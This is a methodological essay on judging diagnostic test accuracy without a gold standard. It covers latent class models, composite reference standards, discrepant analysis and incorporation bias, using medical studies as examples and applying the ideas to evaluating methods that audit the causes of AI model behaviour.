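Estimates from a latent class model can differ a good deal from those based on a majority vote. Walter and Irwig fitted such a model to the verdicts of three radiologists who had checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung's lining. Measured against the majority verdict, the radiologists missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of the cases. The model's estimates were 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, because it allows for cases that most of the radiologists missed.

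Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal published a Bayesian version in 1995. The analyst first gives each unknown a prior distribution, which describes the values that are plausible before seeing the data. For a sensitivity, this is usually a beta distribution. A Beta(80, 20) prior, for example, has a mean of 0.80 and carries about as much weight as 100 earlier cases known to be positive, of which the test detected 80. A computer then draws a true status for each case based on the current accuracies, draws new accuracies based on those statuses, and repeats. After many thousands of rounds, the draws show which values are plausible given both the prior and the data.

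Priors make it possible to analyze two tests in one population by supplying information that the three data points lack. A larger sample cannot replace that information. In the two-test table above, whether the auditing method's sensitivity is nearer 0.80 or 0.70 depends only on the prior, even after a million candidates. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, use priors to include outside knowledge about reference tests, but caution that this requires detailed information about how each study used its reference, including the cut-offs.

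### When two of the tests share errors

Now let the auditing method and the reference share errors as strongly as in the earlier correction example, with a covariance of 0.10 among the real causes and 0.03 among the false ones. Weighted by prevalence, this adds 0.051 to their overall covariance, which rises from 0.096 to 0.147. The third method's errors remain independent. Applying the formula for J to the new covariances gives these estimates:

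| | True J | Estimated J, with π fixed at 0.30 | Estimated J, with π estimated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing method | 0.70 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Reference | 0.65 | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| Third method | 0.50 | 0.404 | 0.412 |

The model counts all the extra agreement as accuracy, so the two methods that share errors look better than they are. The third method looks worse than it is because it agrees only weakly with two methods that appear excellent. In the full fit, the auditing method's sensitivity and specificity are estimated at 0.95 and 0.94 instead of 0.80 and 0.90. An evaluator who used these results to choose between methods would underrate the only one whose errors are independent.

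Walter and Irwig warned of this, and their own X-ray data may be an example. The second radiologist appeared to be the least accurate, but they note that this may be only because the other two made correlated errors. They also summarize Vacek's 1985 work on designs with two tests and two populations. Positively correlated errors generally made those tests look too accurate too, and the estimated prevalence could be too high or too low.

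Pepe and Janes measured the size of the problem on real data, using three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true status was known from a gold standard. They fitted the model without the gold standard and then compared the results:

| | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, actual | Specificity, model | Specificity, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.841 | 0.664 | 0.871 | 0.599 |
| Test 2 | 0.762 | 0.625 | 0.867 | 0.640 |
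| Test 3 | 0.898 | 0.751 | 0.688 | 0.463 |

The tests' actual J values are between 0.21 and 0.27, which is poor, but the model estimated them to be between 0.59 and 0.71. It also estimated a 99% probability of impairment for the 207 people who were positive on all three tests, when only 63% were impaired. A check against the gold standard confirmed that the tests' errors were positively correlated.

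Survey answers show the same effect outside medicine. Spencer recounts a study by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, who asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades and compared the answers with the university's records. According to the latent class model, the first question missed 2.1% of the people who had received a D or an F, but the records showed that it missed 26.2%. For the third question the figures were 1.2% and 25.0%. Graduates who forget or conceal a bad grade on one question will probably do so on another, and the model counts their consistency as accuracy. The model did correctly identify the second question as the worst, with 45.1% missed according to the model and 59.0% according to the records. Even a badly biased model can therefore get a ranking right if the difference in quality is large enough.

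### Why a good fit is weak evidence

With three tests, researchers cannot detect the problem from the data. The model has seven unknowns for seven data points, so it can reproduce the data exactly even when its assumptions are false. In the example with shared errors, the wrong accuracies predict all eight counts perfectly. Pepe and Janes therefore conclude that researchers should be very wary of using the method with only three tests. Hui and Walter's design has the same problem, with six unknowns and six data points.

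A fourth test leaves six spare data points, which analysts can use to check whether the fitted model predicts the observed counts. These checks miss many violations of the independence assumption. Van Smeden and colleagues showed in 2016 that the standard tests of fit often fail to detect shared errors in small samples. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) reports a much larger simulation, which fitted a model that assumed independence to 504,000 datasets with four tests, the first two of which shared errors among diseased patients.

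The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the first two tests by 0.094, and in some datasets by almost 0.40. Its 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, contained the true sensitivities of those tests only about 18% of the time. Larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong values, so with 5,000 participants they contained the true sensitivities only about 5% of the time. The three checks of overall fit detected a problem in 65% to 74% of all datasets, but in only 42% to 59% of those with 500 participants.

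Checks on individual pairs of tests did worse. The most common one compares each pair's observed correlation with the correlation the model predicts. It flagged the pair that shared errors in 12% of datasets, and flagged the third and fourth tests, whose errors were independent, in 65%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain why with a case in which all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Shared errors raise the agreement between the first two tests from 82% to 87%. The model fits this by raising their estimated accuracy, but it then predicts 79% agreement between the other two tests, when the observed agreement is 82%. The mismatch therefore appears in the wrong pair, and an analyst who adds a correction wherever the check finds a misfit will usually correct the wrong one. The check worked when the independent tests were much more accurate than the pair that shared errors.

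Analysts who know errors are correlated still have to choose how to model the correlation. They might assume that some cases are harder than others for every test, or that some are so clear that no test gets them wrong. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that with few tests, the data may not distinguish between models with different forms of dependence, and that choosing the wrong model biases the estimates. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a methods paper on schistosomiasis, these models are usually hard to tell apart even with as many as ten tests. Few studies have that many, and an AI audit is unlikely to have ten separate ways of establishing a cause.

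*Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies. Most assumed conditional independence, and more than a quarter reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance.

### Adding dependence terms, priors and verified cases

The most direct remedy is to include the shared errors in the model. Dendukuri and Joseph proposed a Bayesian way to do this in 2001. In the example, the probability that the auditing method and the reference both accept a real cause becomes Se1 × Se2 + c1, where c1 is the covariance of their results among real causes. A second term, c0, is the corresponding covariance among false causes.

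These terms add unknowns, and one correlated pair brings the total for three tests to nine, with only seven data points. Four tests with one correlated pair have 11 unknowns and 15 data points, which may be manageable, but allowing every pair to share errors raises the number of unknowns to 21. The analyst therefore has to know in advance which tests are likely to err together, or use priors to make up for the shortage of data. The tests' accuracies limit how large a covariance can be. In the example, c1 cannot exceed 0.14 and c0 cannot exceed 0.045. An analyst who knows only that the errors overlap could spread the prior between zero and those limits.

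*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested how much dependence terms help. It used simulated data resembling studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease) and childhood tuberculosis, and a fourth setting where tests shared errors among both the diseased and the healthy. A model that included the correct pairs of correlated tests was less biased than the independence model in every setting where the independence model was biased, but the bias did not always disappear. In the tuberculosis setting with 2,000 participants, the model overestimated the first test's sensitivity by 0.072 on average, even though it had the same form as the process that generated the data. In the HIV setting, the independence model fitted badly but its estimates were unbiased, so a bad fit does not prove that the accuracy estimates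 are wrong.

The same simulations tested a method for analysts who do not know which tests are correlated. It includes a correlation term for every pair of tests and uses priors that pull small terms towards zero. When only the diseased group had correlated errors, this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs. When both groups had them, the estimates were much more biased, and the fitting procedure did not converge in 22% of datasets. Audits may well resemble this harder setting, because two AI systems that overlook the same real causes may also accept the same false ones.

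*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, another simulation study, supports using the approach in practice. It found that modelling dependence between tests among people with the disease reduces precision only slightly, even when researchers are unsure whether any exists. It also found that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating a flawed test as a gold standard.

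That last finding does not always hold. In the auditing example with strongly shared errors, treating the reference as perfect gives the auditing method a J of 0.79, while the latent class model gives 0.88. The true value is 0.70, so the simpler approach is closer. A flawed reference lowers the measured accuracy and shared errors raise it, so the two biases partly cancel when the reference is treated as perfect. The latent class model removes only the first bias. If the errors were independent, only the latent class model would give the right value.

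Verifying the truth for some cases is a stronger remedy, because it adds information that agreement alone cannot provide. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that having a gold standard for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

Verifying a modest number of candidates can be enough to cast doubt on the model's estimate. Suppose an evaluator picks 200 of the example's 1,000 candidates at random and investigates each until its status is beyond reasonable doubt. About 60 will be real causes, and the auditing method will have accepted about 48 of them. That is a sensitivity of 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 0.95. The evaluator should choose the candidates at random because the causes easiest to verify are probably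 also the easiest for the auditing method to recognize.

### What the hidden class stands for

Verification also requires a definition of the truth, and a latent class model does not supply one. The model divides cases into two groups in whatever way best explains the agreement among the tests. Calling one group "diseased" is the analyst's interpretation. Pepe and Janes object that researchers use the method to measure how accurately tests detect a disease nobody has defined, and they write in their working paper that one cannot endorse the results "as being scientific". In the milder published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions with a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the test results arise.

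For example, a model fitted to several malaria tests that detect parasites would estimate how well each test detects infection, not how well it identifies patients whose fever is caused by malaria.

Spencer, building on a result that Uebersax published in 1988, shows that a mismatch between the hidden class and the truth makes tests look better than they are. The argument assumes that the tests respond to the hidden class and carry no further information about the truth. Suppose that three AI judges assess candidate causes but actually detect whether an explanation sounds plausible. A latent class model might correctly estimate that one judge detects plausibility with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. If 80% of real causes and 30% of false ones sound plausible, that judge's sensitivity for real causes is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.77. Its specificity is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30,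 or 0.68. The judges' errors about plausibility could be completely independent, so the model would fit well even though its estimates were far too high.

Studies of criminal trials can reasonably define a correct verdict by whether the defendant committed the crime or by whether the prosecution proved it. Acquitting a guilty defendant because the evidence in court was too weak is an error under the first definition but correct under the second. Judges and juries see the same evidence, so their agreement may reflect the strength of the case more than who committed the crime.

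A defender of latent class analysis can reply that every reference standard depends on a choice of definition, and that combining tests with different weaknesses may identify the intended condition better than any single test. This reply is strongest when the tests use different kinds of evidence and the researchers define the condition beforehand. Claims about a prompt can meet both requirements. The cut-offs that Karvonen and colleagues set supply a definition, and an evaluator could combine editing experiments with methods that don't use those results. Nobody has an equally clear definition for claims about a model's motives, so even if several tools agreed perfectly, it would still be unclear what they had detected.

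## Combining several flawed tests by a fixed rule

A *composite reference standard* starts with a definition of the condition, whereas a latent class model leaves the condition undefined until an analyst interprets the hidden class. Researchers choose several imperfect tests, leaving out the index test, and fix a rule that classifies the condition as present or absent for every pattern of results. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test When a Gold Standard Does Not Exist*, named the method and worked out its statistics, although some laboratories were already using such rules.

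Alonzo and Pepe use the example of chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection. Cell culture almost never gives a false positive for chlamydia but misses some infections, and PCR finds many of those. They therefore count a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR is positive.

### Three rules for three tests

Under the *any-positive* rule, the combined result is positive if at least one test is positive. The *all-positive* rule requires every test to be positive, and a majority rule requires more than half to be. Suppose three tests of candidate causes each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and their errors are conditionally independent. The any-positive rule misses a real cause only if all three tests miss it, which has a probability of 0.40³ = 0.064. But it rejects a false cause only if all three tests reject it, which has a probability of 0.90³ = 0.729.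 The all-positive rule accepts a real cause with probability 0.60³ = 0.216 and a false one with probability 0.10³ = 0.001. The majority rule accepts a real cause if exactly two tests are positive (3 × 0.60² × 0.40 = 0.432) or all three are (0.216), for a total probability of 0.648.

With 1,000 candidates of which 100 are real, a prevalence of 10%, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real causes accepted | False causes accepted | Share of accepted causes that are real |
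|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Any positive | 0.94 | 0.73 | 94 | 244 | 28% |
| Two of three | 0.65 | 0.97 | 65 | 25 | 72% |
| All positive | 0.22 | 0.999 | 22 | 1 | 96% |

The any-positive rule has the highest Youden's J of the four, at 0.67, but it is the worst reference here for measuring an auditing method's sensitivity. If a method has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.90, and its errors are independent of the reference's, its apparent sensitivity is 0.29 against the any-positive rule, 0.38 against one test alone, 0.60 against two of three and 0.77 against the all-positive rule. Most of the candidates that the any-positive rule accepts are false, so a good auditing method rejects them, and each rejection counts as a miss. The apparent specificity varies much less, from 0.84 against the all-positive rule to 0.89 against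 the any-positive rule.

Combining tests helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the three tests always gave the same result, every rule would reproduce a single test's 0.60 and 0.90. In *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013) therefore advise choosing tests that examine different biological aspects of a disease. They also suggest that the people who read one test should not see the results of the others.

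Rules can also give more weight to better tests. Researchers in one tuberculosis study used a points system to decide whether patients were taking their medicine. They gave two points for a positive urine test and one point each for hospital records, the patient's own report and an observer seeing the tablets taken. Three points counted as adherence.

### Why another test can make the reference worse

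It seems natural that a reference built from more evidence should be more accurate. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, showed algebraically that this is often false for the any-positive rule. When the components err independently, the composite's accuracy is:

composite sensitivity = 1 − ∏ (1 − Sek)

composite specificity = ∏ Spk

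Here Sek and Spk are the sensitivity and specificity of component k. Each new component multiplies the combined specificity by its own, which lowers it unless the component never gives a false positive. The combined sensitivity rises, but by less each time, because fewer real cases remain to be found. In the example with 10% prevalence, the auditing method's apparent sensitivity falls from 0.38 with one component to 0.33 with two, 0.29 with three and 0.25 with five.

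Schiller and colleagues conclude that the any-positive rule is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's. If the composite and the index test share errors, the index test can look more accurate than it is.

Tuberculosis in children shows how much specificity a composite can lose. Researchers in South Africa have used a rule that counts a child as having the disease if culture, a sputum smear, a chest X-ray or a skin test is positive. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy in Childhood Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a latent class study, estimates sensitivities of 60%, 22%, 64% and 75% for these four tests. It estimates that specificity is close to 100% for culture and smear, 78% for the X-ray and 69% for the skin test. If the errors are independent, the composite has a sensitivity of 97%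 but a specificity of only 54%, so it labels almost half of the children without tuberculosis as having it. A composite of culture and smear alone would have a specificity near 100%, but its sensitivity would be at most 69% unless the two tests tend to catch different cases.

### The exchange in the BMJ

Medical researchers have argued both for and against composites in the *BMJ*. Naaktgeboren and colleagues argued for them in 2013, on the grounds that a fixed rule is transparent, other researchers can reproduce it, and it resembles the criteria doctors already use for conditions such as rheumatic fever. They did not claim that a composite removes all bias, and they acknowledged that choosing the rule is subjective.

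They illustrated the effect of that choice with 100 samples tested for trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection. The component tests are culture and microscopy, and the index test is a rapid antigen test:

| Culture | Microscopy | Rapid test positive | Rapid test negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 25 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 10 | 3 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 | 55 |

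The rapid test has a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.98 under the any-positive rule. The same results give 0.96 and 0.80 under the all-positive rule. Naaktgeboren and colleagues ask researchers to choose the rule before the study, justify it, and publish the counts for every combination of results.

Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, replied that researchers usually treat the composite as free of error. A child with one doubtful skin test then counts as much as a child with four positive results. They also objected that composites do not make studies comparable, because the apparent accuracy changes with prevalence. In the auditing example, raising the prevalence from 10% to 50% raises the method's apparent sensitivity against the any-positive rule from 0.29 to 0.64, with no change in any of the tests.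 The critics recommended latent class models that allow for dependence between tests. Four of the seven had also co-written the 2013 article.

The two sides agree on much of the arithmetic. Naaktgeboren and colleagues also warned that, after a certain point, extra tests add only false positives. The two sides disagree more about whether researchers need a yes-or-no verdict. Dendukuri and colleagues accept that doctors need one to decide whom to treat, but argue that researchers can study accuracy using probabilities.

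The critics are right that a composite can be badly wrong while looking objective. Xie and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of a urine test for pneumococcal pneumonia, in which a latent class analysis suggested that the urine test was more sensitive than the composite of cultures used to judge it. But latent class analysis, the method they prefer, requires assumptions about shared errors that analysts often cannot check with the data. With a composite, anyone can see what counts as disease and recalculate the result under another rule. Analysts also need the full table of counts that Naaktgeboren and colleagues ask for to fit a latent class model, so publishing it would help both users of composites and their critics.

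### Retesting only the disagreements

Running a second reference test on everyone is expensive, so laboratories have often used it only on the cases where the new test and the old reference disagree. They then changed the reference result wherever the second test contradicted it. This method, called *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution, resembles a composite and costs less, but the new test's result partly determines which cases get the second test.

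The US Food and Drug Administration explains the problem with an example of 220 people in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In this example the second test, the resolver, is always right:

| New test | Old reference | People | Who really have the condition | Whom discrepant analysis counts as having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 40 |
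| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 0 |

Before the retesting, the new test and the old reference agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. The resolver matches the new test in eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the agreement to 219 people, or 99.5%. Agreement could not have fallen, because only the disagreements are retested. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. Deciding these nine cases by coin flip would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

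The new test's apparent sensitivity rises from 90.9% to 97.8%, further from the true 86.3%. This happens even with a perfect resolver, because the resolver is not used on the six people whom both tests missed. The apparent specificity rises from 97.2% to 100%, which is closer to the true 99.4%.

Evaluators of AI audits could easily make the same mistake. If an auditing method names a cause that the reference rejects, it is natural to investigate again and correct the reference if the method was right. The method's score will then tend to rise even if the method is mediocre, because nobody reopens the cases where the method and the reference agreed on a wrong answer.

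### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Laboratories were using discrepant analysis by 1984, and it became popular for evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia and other infections. According to Alonzo and Pepe, Alula Hadgu published the first concerns about it in 1996. Hadgu and William Miller then showed that the method makes a new test look more accurate than it is, even when the resolver is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998) also found, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, that the bias is usually upward.

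Defenders replied that the alternative was to keep using culture, which everyone knew to be flawed. An example shows why this was reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected, culture finds 60 of them and gives no false positives, and a new test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. If the errors are independent, comparison with culture gives the correct sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95, because it counts 45 of the new test's 99 positive results as false when only nine are. Discrepant analysis with a perfect resolver correctly identifies those nine and gives a specificity of 0.99. Its sensitivity of 0.94 is slightly too high.

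The defence is weaker when the new test is poor. If the new test's sensitivity were only 0.60, discrepant analysis would estimate it at 0.71. Discrepant analysis is also misleading when the resolver shares the new test's errors. If both were DNA tests and contamination produced the same nine false positives in each, discrepant analysis would count them as infections and give a specificity of 1.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates computed by discrepant analysis*, gave some support to each side. As Alonzo and Pepe summarize it, they showed that an imperfect resolver can make the bias even larger than Hadgu and Miller had found, but that discrepant analysis is sometimes less biased than culture. Discrepant analysis estimated specificity reasonably well but sensitivity poorly.

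Alonzo and Pepe compared the approaches on 324 specimens from clinics in China and Taiwan. The index test was an immunoassay, which detects proteins from the bacterium, and PCR was the second reference test:

| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 20/23 = 0.870 | 294/301 = 0.977 |
| Discrepant analysis | 24/26 = 0.923 | 295/298 = 0.990 |
| Composite (culture or PCR positive) | 24/29 = 0.828 | 292/295 = 0.990 |

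The composite required PCR on all 301 culture-negative specimens, including 294 that were also negative on the immunoassay. Only two of those 294 were positive on PCR, but they lowered the sensitivity from 0.889 to 0.828, and nine would have lowered it to 0.667. A few infections missed by both culture and the immunoassay can change the sensitivity a great deal, and discrepant analysis can't detect them because it doesn't retest specimens that are negative on both tests.

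The remedy is to retest a random sample of the agreements as well, and to weight each result by the number of cases it represents. In the FDA's example, an evaluator could retest all the disagreements, all 40 people positive on both tests, and a random third of the 171 people negative on both. On average, that third would include two of the six people whom both tests missed. Counting each of them as three gives the true sensitivity of 44/51, or 86.3%. A sample with only one of them would give an estimate of 91.7%, and a sample with three would give 81.5%.

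Sampling thus removes the bias but adds uncertainty. In the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe calculate that retesting half of the double negatives would raise the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by 15%. According to the FDA, the estimate is also unbiased only if the resolver is a proper reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call for more research on whether the sampling versions remove enough bias in practice.

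Researchers have continued to use discrepant analysis since the dispute. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, a study in Chinese hospitals, reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine after researchers resolved the disagreements by DNA sequencing. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes a better approach, in which researchers investigated disagreements to learn what had gone wrong but left the accuracy figures unchanged.

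### When the index test is part of its own reference

Discrepant analysis lets the index test influence the reference indirectly. *Incorporation bias* arises when the index test is part of the reference, so the evaluation partly compares the test with itself.

Suppose the composite contains all three tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and one of them is also the index test. Under the any-positive rule, the reference is positive whenever the index test is, so the index test cannot have a false positive and its apparent specificity is 1, however bad it is. Under the all-positive rule, the reference is positive only when the index test is, so its apparent sensitivity is 1. The problem is harder to notice under a majority rule because the results are believable. At a prevalence of 10%, the apparent sensitivity is 0.75 and the apparent specificity is 0.91.

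Incorporation does not always raise both figures. Under the any-positive rule in this example, apparent sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.44 because the other two tests add many false positives that the index test correctly classifies as negative.

*Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (Karch, Koch and colleagues, 2016) examines a case where the problem is hard to avoid. Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease is a fatal brain disease that only an autopsy can confirm with certainty. To diagnose living patients, doctors require rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three tests. One of those tests checks spinal fluid for a protein called 14-3-3. Researchers rechecking that test's accuracy often have to compare it against criteria that include the test itself.

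Karch and colleagues simulated 378 versions of such a study. Scoring the protein test against the criteria overstated its specificity by up to 20 percentage points. The sensitivity estimate ranged from 26 points too low to 24 points too high, and was too high in more than three quarters of the versions. In the version they considered most realistic, sensitivity and specificity were both overstated by about 5 points.

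Using only autopsied patients avoided incorporation bias but created another. The simulations assumed that autopsies were more likely when the protein test and the criteria disagreed. Estimated sensitivity was then nearly unbiased, but estimated specificity was 7 to 24 points too low, because patients who were correctly negative on both were rarely autopsied. An evaluator would risk a similar distortion by reserving expensive retraining experiments for disputed causes and scoring an auditing method only on those.

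Incorporation may be harder to notice in an audit than when a test is listed among the criteria. If investigators read the auditing method's report before deciding whether an ambiguous experimental result confirms a cause, the report becomes part of the reference. The FDA recommends building a composite independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens. For audits, this would mean fixing the experiments, cut-offs and rule before anyone sees the method's findings.

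### A composite for the cause of a natural behaviour

Three kinds of evidence could serve as components of a composite. Investigators can edit the prompt and check whether the behaviour changes. They can remove suspected examples from the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour becomes rarer. For models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some answers over others, they can check whether the scores favoured answers that show the behaviour. No source appears to have combined all three.

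The main difficulty is that these methods test different claims. The renaming experiment with Gemma tests only a claim about the prompt, but under an any-positive rule, a positive result would be enough to confirm the explanation that tutorials in the training data caused Gemma's error. Reward inspection has a similar weakness, because a reward may favour a behaviour that the model had already learned from its data.

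A composite should therefore start from one kind of claim, and evaluators should apply the same rule to every candidate of that kind. For the tutorial explanation, the rule could require that removing the tutorials makes the error rarer and that the error appears mainly in prompts resembling the tutorials. If evaluators checked some candidates by retraining and others only by editing prompts, they would be doing what Naaktgeboren and colleagues call differential verification. Researchers often mislabel this as a composite, and it can seriously bias the results.

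Even with suitable component tests, the "any one positive" rule is dangerous for open-ended investigations, where people or AI agents can propose almost unlimited explanations. Suppose they propose 200 candidates, of which five are real, and three independent experiments each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, as above. The rule accepts about 53 false causes and nearly all five real ones, so only 8% of the accepted causes are real. Scored against these accepted causes, an auditing method that finds 80% of real causes would appear to find 16%. A method that tended to accept the same plausible but false explanations as the experiments would score better.

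Stricter rules accept fewer false causes but also miss more real ones. Requiring two positive results out of three gives about three real causes and five or six false ones. The all-positive rule gives about one real cause and usually no false ones. It also takes fewer experiments than running all three on every candidate, because investigators can stop testing a candidate at its first negative result. If they edited prompts first and left retraining until last, they would need to retrain for only about four of the 200 candidates. Investigators could also use stricter cut-offs within each experiment. If this raised each experiment's specificity to 0.99 without reducing sensitivity, 45% of the causes accepted by the any-positive rule would be real.

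Evaluators could also measure sensitivity on the candidates that every experiment accepts and specificity on those that every experiment rejects, leaving out the rest. In the earlier example with 10% prevalence, this gives a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.89, close to the true values of 0.80 and 0.90. But when real causes are as rare as five in 200, evaluators would need thousands of candidates to find enough that every experiment accepts. The causes that pass every experiment are also likely to be the strongest ones, so the method's sensitivity to weaker causes could be much lower than the measured value.

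## What happened when latent class models met patient data

Researchers have fitted latent class models to patients' test results for several infections and concluded that a trusted reference test misses many cases. That conclusion is more convincing when evidence from outside the model supports it, such as the patients' later illness or the biology of the test. Studies of campylobacter, melioidosis and leptospirosis differ considerably in how much of this evidence they have.

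### Campylobacter

Campylobacter is the most common cause of bacterial gastroenteritis worldwide. Laboratories usually detect it by growing it from stool, but the bacteria are fragile and may not grow if they spend too long in ordinary air. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, analysed samples from 623 patients at hospitals in Bordeaux and Lyon. Each sample had five tests: culture, PCR and three immunoenzymatic tests, which detect proteins from the bacterium.

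All five tests were negative in 522 patients and positive in 41. Only 60 patients had conflicting results, and those conflicts provide most of the information about the tests' errors. Asselineau and colleagues fitted three models with different assumptions about which tests share errors. They compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters:

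| Tests that may share errors | Predicted all positive (observed 41) | Predicted all negative (observed 522) | Improvement in AIC | Overall checks of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 519.6 | – | All reject the model |
| All five | 42.4 | 521.2 | 17.6 | All reject the model |
| The three protein tests | 40.2 | 522.1 | 29.6 | None rejects it, narrowly |

The third model also makes the most biological sense, because the three protein tests work in similar ways. Under this model, culture has a sensitivity of 82.1% (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 90.1%), and the prevalence is 10.5%, compared with 9.0% according to culture. By these estimates, about 65 patients were infected, and culture missed about a dozen of them. Two of the protein tests had a sensitivity and specificity above 97%. When culture was the reference, the newer tests' positive results looked 12% to 18% less reliable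 than they did under the model.

Asselineau and colleagues checked the fit unusually carefully. When most patterns of results are rare, the standard checks give false alarms at the wrong rate, which here ranged from 0.2% to 11.6% instead of the intended 5%. The researchers therefore simulated 500 datasets from each model to see how much misfit chance alone would produce. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, also found that such simulation improves the checks when data are sparse. Asselineau and colleagues then left out each protein test in turn, which widened the intervals but barely changed the estimates.

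Some doubt remains about the chosen model because it left agreement unexplained in two pairs of tests. One of the summary checks still rejected the model (p = 0.03) in an earlier report of this analysis, a conference abstract collected in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017).

The biology makes it believable that culture misses infections, but does not show how many. The study did not follow the patients or use a better test to check whether the dozen or so extra cases were real, so the 82% figure is only the model's estimate.

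### Melioidosis

*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) had more outside evidence. It reanalysed results from 320 patients with fever and suspected melioidosis at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Culture was positive in 119 (37.2%). The patients also had four blood tests for antibodies.

The researchers fixed the specificity of culture at 100%, because healthy people do not normally carry the bacterium. For everything else, they used priors that favoured no particular value. A model with independent errors predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 69 did. The researchers then allowed the errors of the four antibody tests to be correlated among infected patients, and this model fitted much better. It estimated a prevalence of 61.6% and a sensitivity of only 60.2% for culture.

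The four antibody tests included the discarded one that Lim and colleagues defended. When culture was the reference, the test's specificity was 73.1%, and 64.5% of its positive results counted as correct. The model estimated these figures at 97.9% and 98.3%.

To check the prevalence, Limmathurotsakul and colleagues graded the patients on what happened during and after their hospital stay, using criteria that did not include the antibody tests:

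- The 119 patients with a positive culture had definite melioidosis.
- Another 34 probably had it. Scans of 33 showed abscesses in the liver or spleen that are typical of the disease, and one patient came back with a positive culture.
- A further 83 possibly had it. Of these, 63 improved on antibiotics that work against melioidosis, and 20 died before any improvement was visible.
- The remaining 84 probably did not have it, because they had another diagnosis or recovered without effective antibiotics.

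Counting only the definite and probable cases gives a prevalence of 47.8%, and adding all the possible ones gives 73.7%. The model's estimate of 61.6% lies between the two. By the same counts, the sensitivity of culture is between 50% (119/236) and 78% (119/153). If the probable cases are real, culture missed at least a fifth of the infections, regardless of the model's estimate. *Burden and Risk Factors of Melioidosis in Southeast Asia* reports that later samples from a patient are often positive after a first negative one.

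This evidence does not confirm the exact figure. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reanalysed the same patients in 2023 and added a model in which the antibody tests could share errors among both infected and uninfected people. The last column below divides the 37.2% of patients with a positive culture by each estimate of its sensitivity:

| Patients among whom the antibody tests may share errors | Sensitivity of culture (95% credible interval) | Specificity of the discarded test | Implied prevalence |
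|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% (53–69) | 97% | 61% |
| Infected only | 60% (52–69) | 97% | 62% |
| Uninfected only | 74% (59–97) | 88% | 50% |
| Both | 67% (57–79) | 95% | 56% |

The last model fitted best. For example, it predicted that 58 patients would be negative on every test, close to the actual 60, while the model chosen in 2010 predicted 50. A likely reason for the higher sensitivity is that many healthy people in northeast Thailand have antibodies from contact with the bacterium in the environment. If such a person is positive on several antibody tests, a model that does not allow for shared false positives will tend to treat those results as an infection that culture missed.

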